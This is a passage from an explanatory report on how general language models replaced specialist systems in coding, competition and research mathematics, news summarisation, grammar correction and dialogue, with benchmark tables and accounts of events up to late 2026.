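By 2025 developers wanted more than single functions and were using coding agents, in which a model reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again, often over hundreds of steps. OpenAI reused the name Codex for its own agent and released a model for it, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025, about a month after GPT-5. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes the model as a version of GPT-5 with further training on building projects, finding bugs, reorganising large programs and reviewing other people's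 changes. OpenAI recommended it only for agentic coding and kept GPT-5 as its general-purpose model.

The variant's lead over GPT-5 on the best-known test, SWE-bench Verified, was small. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a repair counts only if the project's tests then pass. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex* reports a score of 74.5 percent for GPT-5-Codex, and Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* reports 72.8 percent for GPT-5. The extra training had a larger effect on how much the model computed for each request. When OpenAI's employees used it, GPT-5-Codex produced 93.7 percent fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the lightest tenth of requests and spent twice as long on the heaviest tenth.

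OpenAI went on releasing coding variants up to GPT-5.3-Codex, in early 2026. Then, on 5 March 2026, it released GPT-5.4. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the company calls it the first of its mainline reasoning models to incorporate the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and says the name is partly meant to simplify the choice between models. OpenAI's figures allow a comparison of the merged model with both of its predecessors:

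| Test | GPT-5.2 (general) | GPT-5.3-Codex (coding) | GPT-5.4 (merged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing real software) | 55.6% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (typing commands to a computer) | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using desktop programs) | 47.3% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| GDPval (office work, matching or beating professionals) | 70.9% | 70.9% | 83.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored about two points lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench and the same or higher on the other tests. That is a much better result than Raffel and colleagues got in 2019, when sharing T5's weights across tasks lowered its accuracy on most of them. OpenAI did not explain how it combined the models. It may have trained GPT-5.4 on the same coding exercises as GPT-5.3-Codex, on examples that GPT-5.3-Codex had produced, or both.

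A separate coding model lets a company improve coding without waiting for the next general release. Once the general model catches up, a second model is mostly a nuisance, especially for customers whose work mixes programming with documents and spreadsheets. Given these incentives, OpenAI could well split coding off and merge it again.

### How long a task models can finish

A HumanEval problem takes a programmer a few minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures longer work by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then giving the same tasks to models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR estimated this horizon at 9 seconds for GPT-3, about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for the best models of March 2025.

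*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. Some press accounts, including Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), gave the horizon as about a working week, which is somewhat longer than 27 hours.

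A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and its horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50 percent success and about one hour for 80 percent. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that scores also fall substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

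The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

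The dispute over what the horizons mean for ordinary work is sharper. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may arise because the projections convert scores on other benchmarks into METR's units. But OpenAI's report of November 2026 also suggests a large gap. In October the company's agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. So the 50 percent horizon on real assignments at OpenAI is probably a few hours, not 27.

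Models also do worse when answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models have still improved in this area, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

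### Why code was easy to merge

Code is text, so a language model needs almost no alteration to handle it. For Codex, Chen and colleagues added tokens for runs of blank space to GPT-3's vocabulary, because Python programs are full of indentation. This cut the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30 percent. The model was still trained to predict the next token, and the loss again fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 9 percent, compared with about 5 percent in Kaplan and colleagues' measurements on ordinary text.

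Code is also plentiful, since programmers have published it for decades for their own reasons. Aryabumi and colleagues used a public collection that held 139 billion tokens after filtering, more than forty times as many as English Wikipedia supplied for GPT-3. Much of the code comes with comments and documentation that describe it in ordinary language.

A computer can run a program and check the result without a person reading the code, as in the HumanEval benchmark. Developers also use such checks in training, using reinforcement learning to reward a model for programs that pass their tests. An attempt usually takes seconds, and Chen and colleagues ran theirs in an isolated environment where a faulty program could do no damage. A language model can also write a program that controls a robot, but testing that program on a real machine takes as long as the movement does, and a failed attempt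 may break something.

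## Mathematics

Purpose-built systems led competition mathematics until 2024. General models matched them in 2025, and in 2026 began to settle famous open problems. They improved mainly because developers trained them on problems whose answers a computer can check, much as developers were already rewarding models for writing programs that passed tests. The biggest results also depended on the setup around the model, including proof checkers and thousands of copies running in parallel.

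### Minerva

The first large improvement came from training on more technical text. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues at Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, a general model with up to 540 billion parameters, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematical notation. Minerva wrote out its solutions in words and formulas, without a calculator.

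MATH, the main test, consists of problems from high-school competitions, each with a short final answer. The largest PaLM got 8.8 percent of them right and the largest Minerva 33.6 percent. When Minerva generated many solutions to each problem and only the most common answer counted, its score rose to 50.3 percent. This helps because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. The scoring checked only the final answer, so some solutions with faulty reasoning counted as correct.

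Minerva was a specialist made from a general model, as Codex had been. Later general models have all but solved the MATH test.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind also built systems in which a computer checks every step of an argument. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. A very short Lean proof looks like this:

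```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm]
```

The first line states that two whole numbers have the same sum in either order. The second is a tactic, an instruction that changes what remains to be proved. Here it rewrites one side of the equation using a rule from Lean's library, which finishes the proof.

AlphaProof's network takes in what remains to be proved, suggests tactics and estimates how promising the proof attempt is. A search program tries the best suggestions first. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or an updated statement of what remains to be proved. When the search completes a proof, the network trains on its steps. DeepMind adapted this method from AlphaZero, its program for chess and Go. To get enough practice problems, DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. A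 mistranslated problem was still usable, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever the Lean version stated.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system that handles only geometry. A hand-written deduction program lists everything that follows from the known facts about a figure. If that doesn't solve the problem, a language model suggests an addition to the figure, such as the midpoint of a side, and the deduction program runs again. Trinh, Wu and colleagues trained the language model from scratch on 100 million machine-generated examples. The system solved 25 of 30 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main competition for high-school students. The best earlier program had solved 10.

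DeepMind tried both approaches on the 2024 Olympiad. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2, whose language model was built on Gemini, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 points out of 42 reached the silver-medal standard, one point below gold. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

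### The 2025 Olympiad

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Gemini called Deep Think each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. They read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Gemini's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

OpenAI presented its model as a general reasoning model that used no methods designed for the Olympiad. Google prepared Gemini more specifically, training it further on mathematical problems and proofs and adding general advice about Olympiad problems to its instructions. Gemini's Deep Think mode also explores several lines of reasoning at once before it answers.

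Specialist systems had improved too. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five problems, with proofs in Lean. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, dates Aristotle's public release to October 2025. On the Olympiad alone, general models had caught up with the specialists but not passed them. But the general models no longer needed a formal language to compete, so people didn't have to translate the problems by hand as they had in 2024.

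### Learning from checkable answers

The training behind these reasoning models resembles AlphaProof's, in that a model makes many attempts and learns from those that pass a check. The simplest version checks only the final answer, so the model can reason in ordinary language. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, works like this:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several solutions. Some randomness in its choice of words makes the solutions differ.
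2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward, $r$, of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of solutions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those of solutions with a negative $A_i$ less likely.
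5. The procedure repeats over many thousands of problems.

Here $G$ is the number of solutions and std is the standard deviation of their rewards, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model has to succeed occasionally before this kind of training can help, and pretraining makes those first successes possible.

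*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied the method to a general pretrained model without first showing it worked examples of long reasoning. The rewards depended only on correct answers and a required layout. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it began to recheck steps and try other approaches, though no one had written those habits into the training data.

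A proof has no short final answer to compare with a known one. Developers can check it with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, or have another model grade the argument, which is less reliable. In programming, software tests can replace known answers, so a developer can train a single general model on both mathematics and programming in one run.

### General models in 2026

By 2026 a general model could come close to the maximum on research-level mathematics tests. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems written by mathematicians. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0 percent. The same page gives Astra's results for programming, operating a computer and health questions, so OpenAI was not selling a separate mathematics model.

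General models had also started to produce new mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released for general use, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is a decades-old claim about when formulas built from polynomials can be reversed. Several independent mathematicians verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

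OpenAI's biggest result, in September, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity (resistance to flowing) and $f$ is an outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. Viscosity smooths out motion, which works against this "blowup". OpenAI proved that a fluid that starts at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, spinning faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

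OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company ran many agents, all copies of an unreleased model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents worked in groups and could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and exchange messages within their group. Staff asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up.

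They also set some easier problems. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They switched to a better-trained version of the model mid-run when it became available. They used the Codex agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

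A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. In 2024, people had to translate even the statements of six Olympiad problems into formal language.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, that would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

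Earlier human work also shaped the search. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent about a year using Anthropic's models to develop an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their work led in August to a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force, Scientific American reported. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. The company says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's unpublished work, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

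Most of OpenAI's later results needed far fewer agents. In October, it released 377 results from its internal model, most of which came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. So the model had considerable mathematical ability even without thousands of agents. OpenAI did not publish a comparison showing whether a single agent could have solved Navier–Stokes with enough time.

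### The November proofs

On 20 November 2026 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This is a stronger result than OpenAI's, because the fluid must reach infinite speed entirely through its own motion. Terence Tao, a mathematician who has worked on these equations, outlines the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales. The proof then shows that an exact solution exists close to the approximation. Tao notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily and that their paper still needs a proper write-up. The pair and Matei Coiculescu also released a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force. Both proofs have Lean versions.

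The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. If it holds, the standard estimate of the number of primes below $x$ is off by at most roughly $\sqrt{x}\log x$. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the hypothesis to a larger family of functions.

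Alpöge calls the model Claude, and Tao describes it as an internal AI model, so it was probably a version that Anthropic had not released. Alpöge and Claude had worked together for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem. Claude went far ahead from there, and one central construction it proposed astonished Alpöge. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof starts with one of the results OpenAI published on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

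*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how the Lean community verified the proof. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Two programs confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as formulated in Lean's standard mathematical library. This guards against an unnoticed change to a definition that would make the problem easy. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers then accepted every step, so a bug in one of them would not be enough to let a false proof through.

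People do not yet understand the argument well, and Tao expects that to take some time. A Lean proof also does not verify the English proof that accompanies it. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem is still proved, but mathematicians who read the paper are reading a different argument from the one the computer checked.

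### One model and one system

Calling all of these results the work of "AI" hides how much the systems differed:

| Result | Model | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad silver, 2024 | Two specialist systems with parts built on Gemini | Lean, search, a deduction program, translation by hand |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | General reasoning models | Advice and parallel reasoning, in Gemini's case |
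| Navier–Stokes with a force, September 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model; GPT-6 Astra for the Lean version | About 10,000 agents, stored web pages, code tools, redirection by staff, Lean |
| Most of OpenAI's October 2026 results | Unreleased OpenAI model | One prompt to one agent; Lean for many results |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Claude, probably an unreleased version | Months of guidance from a mathematician, Lean |

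One general model can replace several specialist models even as the system around it grows. In the Navier–Stokes run, thousands of agents shared the same weights and differed only in their prompts, their messages and the work they had already done. A 2010s pipeline would have needed a separate program for each role.

Lean is the main specialist component left, and it makes sense to keep it separate from the model because its usefulness as a checker comes from not sharing the model's mistakes. If a language model checked its own 17 million lines, the result would be much less reliable than a check by Lean's kernel.

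The robotics claim is ambiguous in the same way, since one model can run all of a company's robots while each robot still relies on a separate motion planner, safety checks and a person who steps in when it gets stuck. Parallel search will also be harder to copy in robotics, because making 10,000 attempts at once in the real world would require 10,000 robots.

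## Writing, summarising and conversation

A summary, a corrected sentence or a reply to a customer can be good in many ways, so these tasks have no single correct answer. By 2022, people preferred a general model's news summaries to those of specialist models, although standard automatic scores ranked the general model's summaries last. In grammar correction, general models' low scores were justified because the models rewrote text that was already correct. They did not match the best model trained specifically for the task until 2026. Writing tools and voice assistants now use general models alongside smaller models and ordinary programs.

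### News summaries

Around 2020, developers usually built a summariser by fine-tuning a pretrained model on hundreds of thousands of news articles, each paired with text that served as its summary. The CNN/DailyMail dataset used the bullet points that the two outlets published with their articles. XSum used the opening of each BBC article as a summary of the rest. The resulting model imitated the length and style of the summaries in its training data, so producing a different style required different data.

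Suppose an editor wants a two-sentence summary of a report on a dismissed lawsuit, then a short one about a lawyer in the case. In the older design, the first request needs a model trained on summaries of about that length. The second needs another model, such as CTRLSum, that accepts a keyword. With GPT-3, the editor pastes in the article and adds one line for each request:

```
Summarize the above article in 2 sentences.
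Summarize the above article briefly focusing on Alina Habba.
```

These prompts come from Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. They compared text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned GPT-3, with T0 and with BRIO, a leading specialist summariser. To avoid articles the models might have trained on, they used 100 recent articles each from CNN and the BBC. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed and no definition of a good summary provided.

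Goyal and colleagues also computed ROUGE, the usual automatic score, which measures shared wording with a reference summary. One version is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = 100 \times \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}}{m+n}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two summaries in words, and LCS is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. Suppose the reference is "The new campus will open in September 2026". A summary with the same words but the wrong year scores 88. "Pupils must wait until autumn 2026 for their school" is accurate and scores 12.

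| | CNN: chosen as best | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: chosen as best | BBC: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |

For BBC articles, the ROUGE ranking and the readers' ranking are exactly opposite. The ROUGE scores come from older test articles because the recent ones had no suitable reference summaries, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Readers clearly preferred GPT-3 overall, but all three agreed on it for fewer than 30 percent of the articles.

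BRIO's main fault on BBC articles was misleading or incorrect information, which probably came from its training data. The opening of a news article often includes facts that the rest doesn't repeat, so a model trained to produce the opening from the rest learns to add facts that aren't in the text it is given. Goyal and colleagues thought that a specialist model trained on a large set of high-quality summaries might still beat GPT-3.

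### Instruction tuning and size

GPT-3's success could have come from its size or from its instruction tuning. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, separated the two by having people rate summaries from ten language models of different sizes, some instruction-tuned and some not. Three raters judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. These are some of the results for CNN/DailyMail:

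| | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, no examples | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, five examples | 99% | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, 350 million parameters, no examples | 88% | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, no examples | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| Pegasus, a specialist summariser | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 |
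| The collection's own reference summaries | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |

With no examples, the small tuned model beat an untuned one 500 times its size, though Zhang and colleagues had to infer the tuned models' sizes from their product names. Five examples closed most of the gap, so the large untuned model could summarise but, as on other tasks, often failed to follow an instruction without examples. Once, it wrote a summary and then added an unrelated question about the article.

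The experiment could not show which part of instruction tuning helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better training summaries, learning from human preferences, and practice on many other tasks may have helped. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found less benefit from instruction tuning in newer models. Most of the families it tested performed about the same before and after tuning, and the untuned versions were often more faithful to the article. Newer pretraining data may already include many instructions and summaries, which would leave less for the tuning to add. Size still mattered little, since the best small models, with around 3 billion parameters, matched models with 70 billion.

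### How the scores went wrong

ROUGE had worked tolerably while the competing models all learned from the same kind of reference summary. Researchers treated a gap of five points or more as a sign that people would prefer the higher-scoring system, yet people preferred GPT-3, which trailed by about seven points on average. Zhang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L was still useful for comparing general models with one another, but that it favoured specialists over general models. Specialists train on text like the references, which is also why BLEU had favoured specialist translation systems.

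Poor references made this worse. Raters judged only 37 percent of XSum's reference summaries faithful to their articles. Among the systems Zhang and colleagues tested on XSum, those with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to write slightly less faithful summaries. When the researchers replaced the references with summaries by freelance writers, higher-scoring systems tended to write more faithful ones.

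Scores that needed no reference summary also failed to match people's rankings. Developers had trained some of these scores on the old references as examples of accurate summaries, and had tested others only on specialist models, which typically make different mistakes from GPT-3.

Human judgement has limits too. Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers $4 an article for summaries of about 50 words, then asked people to compare these with summaries by the large instruction-tuned GPT-3. Overall the two were rated about equally, but the judges hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At this level of quality, the result therefore depends largely on who is judging. The passages GPT-3 copied from the article averaged 12 words, against 2 for the writers. One of the writers, who paraphrased when summarising, still preferred GPT-3's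 version 57 percent of the time.

### Grammar correction

Early grammar checkers were pipelines. According to Microsoft, the one in Word 97 relied on a full language-processing system. Such a system typically labels each word, works out the structure of the sentence and applies rules written by linguists. Later correctors learned from pairs of faulty and corrected sentences. Some, called taggers, choose an edit for each word from a fixed list, such as deleting it or changing its tense. Others generate the whole corrected sentence. A general model replaces all of these systems, and the user only has to ask it to fix the errors.

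Take "She go home yesterday because she was very tired." A trained corrector changes "go" to "went" and stops. A general model may also change "very tired" to "exhausted", which is known as over-correction. The standard score for grammar correction combines precision $P$, the share of a system's edits that match those of human annotators, with recall $R$, the share of the annotators' edits that the system made:

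$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The general model fixed the only error, so its recall is 100 percent, but half its edits were unnecessary, so its precision is 50 percent. Its score is 56 out of 100. The formula gives precision more weight because these systems often serve language learners, who need to see their own mistakes rather than a rewritten sentence.

The scores below are for BEA-2019, a test made up mostly of English learners' writing. The first two come from *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), and the rest come from *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026).

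| System | Method | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters (2021) | Fine-tuned | 75.9 |
| GECToR, 355 million parameters (2022) | Trained tagger | 73.2 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Two examples in the prompt | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o (2025) | Instruction only | 59.4 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters (2025) | Fine-tuned | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2026) | Instruction to edit as little as possible | 64.9 |
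| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Optimised prompt | 78.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable general model, still scored only about 56 with a plain instruction to fix all errors, well below the much smaller GECToR. Karpo and Chernodub raised that to 73 with a prompt that forbade rewriting, listed 25 permitted kinds of correction, gave eight examples and presented 15 sentences at a time. They then used Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the prompt one change at a time, keeping only changes that raised the score on a separate set of sentences. They tried about a hundred versions for each model whose prompt they tuned. The best prompt for Gemini had a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone, and one of its examples needed no correction.

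The models left more sentences unchanged when they received many at once. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 34 percent when sentences were given singly to 51 percent when 120 were given together. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that the model has less attention for each sentence in a larger batch, but they did not test this. The results also became less fluent as the batches grew.

So a general model can match a trained corrector without any change to its weights. However, its prompt had been tuned on thousands of corrected sentences, which is part of the work that fine-tuning would have required. The comparison also used only one run of each setup. Another option is to fine-tune a general model, which raised GPT-4o's score by 22 points in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026). *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical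 Error Correction* (2026) describes a third option, which is to run the model several times and keep only the edits that appear in enough of the runs.

Unlike ROUGE in summarisation, $F_{0.5}$ measured something users of these tools wanted, but it measures only one kind of correction. Someone polishing a business email may welcome a rewording such as "exhausted", and general models did well early on at tests that allow free rewriting.

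### Conversation

Booking systems of the 2010s divided a conversation among four components. Suppose a customer asks for an Italian restaurant for four on Friday at seven, and wants the details sent to Sam. The components would produce something like this:

```
Intent detection     book_restaurant
State tracking       food=Italian, people=4, day=Friday, time=19:00
Response selection   offer a matching restaurant
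Text generation      "Roma has a table for 4 on Friday at 19:00. Book it?"
```

Intent detection picks one purpose from a fixed list, so the system loses the request about Sam at the first step. A general model instead receives the whole conversation and descriptions of the programs it may use, and writes the commands itself:

```
find_restaurant(food="Italian", people=4, time="Friday 19:00")
book_table(restaurant="Roma", people=4, time="Friday 19:00")
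send_message(to="Sam", text="Dinner at Roma, Friday at 7")
```

The model has replaced all four components, but not the restaurant database, the booking service or the messaging program. The older design's fixed list of fields let an engineer make sure that the system never booked a table without a time. A general model needs a separate check to guarantee this.

### What Grammarly and Alexa run on

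Grammarly, a widely used writing assistant, still relied on dedicated correction models in 2025. Grammarly's *One Model to Rule Them All* explains that it used several large models just to correct grammar and spelling. To make these corrections work offline, its engineers built a trial model with about a billion parameters that handled both tasks. They started from Llama, Meta's general model, but the result was a smaller specialist model rather than a general one. They had also considered T5, but it replaced unusual space characters with ordinary ones, which can change a text's meaning. The trial model processed about 210 tokens a second on a Mac, but it sometimes wrongly changed unusual spellings of names.

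Grammarly has other small models for particular jobs, including one it described in 2024 that runs on an iPhone and learns words the phone's owner uses, such as a pet's nickname. The company also offers broader generative features, such as one that predicts how readers will react to a document, according to Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited*. Google Research's *Grammar checking at Google Search scale* describes using a large "teacher" model to generate cleaner training examples for a smaller grammar corrector.

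Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, took longer to change. Amazon demonstrated a version built on a large language model in September 2023, but Fortune (2024) reported the following June that it was still not ready for release. Former employees blamed a shortage of data and chips, and said Amazon had prioritised other AI products. The company launched the rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in 2025, and by October 2026 it was free to all Amazon Prime members, according to Hively (2026) in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*.

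Alexa+ uses several general models. At the launch, Amazon described a routing system that sends each request to a suitable model, including its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. The models connect to ordinary programs for music, shopping and household devices. Amazon said it did not leave everything to the language models because they can answer the same question differently each time. That variation may be acceptable in a chat but not in response to a request to turn off the lights.

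To cut costs, Amazon has since moved Alexa+ further towards smaller models and fixed responses. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026) summarises internal documents from late 2025 to early 2026, obtained by Business Insider. Amazon was using Claude less and its own models more, storing answers for reuse, and handling more requests with predictable responses that need less computation. The News International's *AI's new metric* (2026) describes Amazon's models as weaker than Anthropic's but cheaper. In July, Constantin's *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (2026) reported that Amazon is retiring most of its Nova models to concentrate on a single new one, so the line-up may change again.

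Requests with several parts, like the dinner and the message to Sam, may still be difficult. Amazon said at the launch that Alexa+ could book a restaurant and text the plan to a friend. But Bonggolto (2026) writes in *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* that Alexa+ can't carry out several connected tasks from one request, and that an unreleased project, Moonraker, would add this ability. Alexa+ may manage only some combinations. Moonraker could need more than $100 million worth of processors in 2026, and Amazon staff were debating whether to delay it or scale it back.

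## Why the language tasks merged and where specialists remain

Seven causes explain most of the move from specialist language models to general ones. The four cases are weaker evidence for these causes than four independent cases would be, because they share the same models. When OpenAI enlarged and tuned GPT-3, translation, programming and summarising all improved together, so these improvements are closer to one observation than to three.

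### Homogenisation and the Bitter Lesson

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", calls the general pattern homogenisation, meaning that more and more applications share the same methods. From the 1990s, one learning algorithm could serve many applications, but experts still wrote separate code to pick out the useful features of a sentence or image. From about 2010, one network architecture could learn those features itself. With foundation models, applications began to share the trained model too. By 2021 almost every leading language system was adapted from one of a few models, such as BERT or T5. Improving a shared model could benefit every system built on it, but those systems could also all inherit its faults.

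A field can be homogenised in this sense and still have one model per task. When language researchers fine-tuned BERT, their models shared a starting point but ended up with different weights for each task.

The other well-known statement of the thesis, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), is older and broader. It argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people play. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and statistical methods had already won in speech recognition. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds back progress, while computation keeps getting cheaper.

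The Bitter Lesson explains why linguists' rules and the restaurant tracker's fixed lists disappeared, but not why one model took over many tasks. Sutton recommends search and learning, and AlphaProof, a specialist, used both on a large scale. Many specialist networks, each trained on plenty of data, would fit the lesson as well as one general model does.

### How language researchers experienced the change

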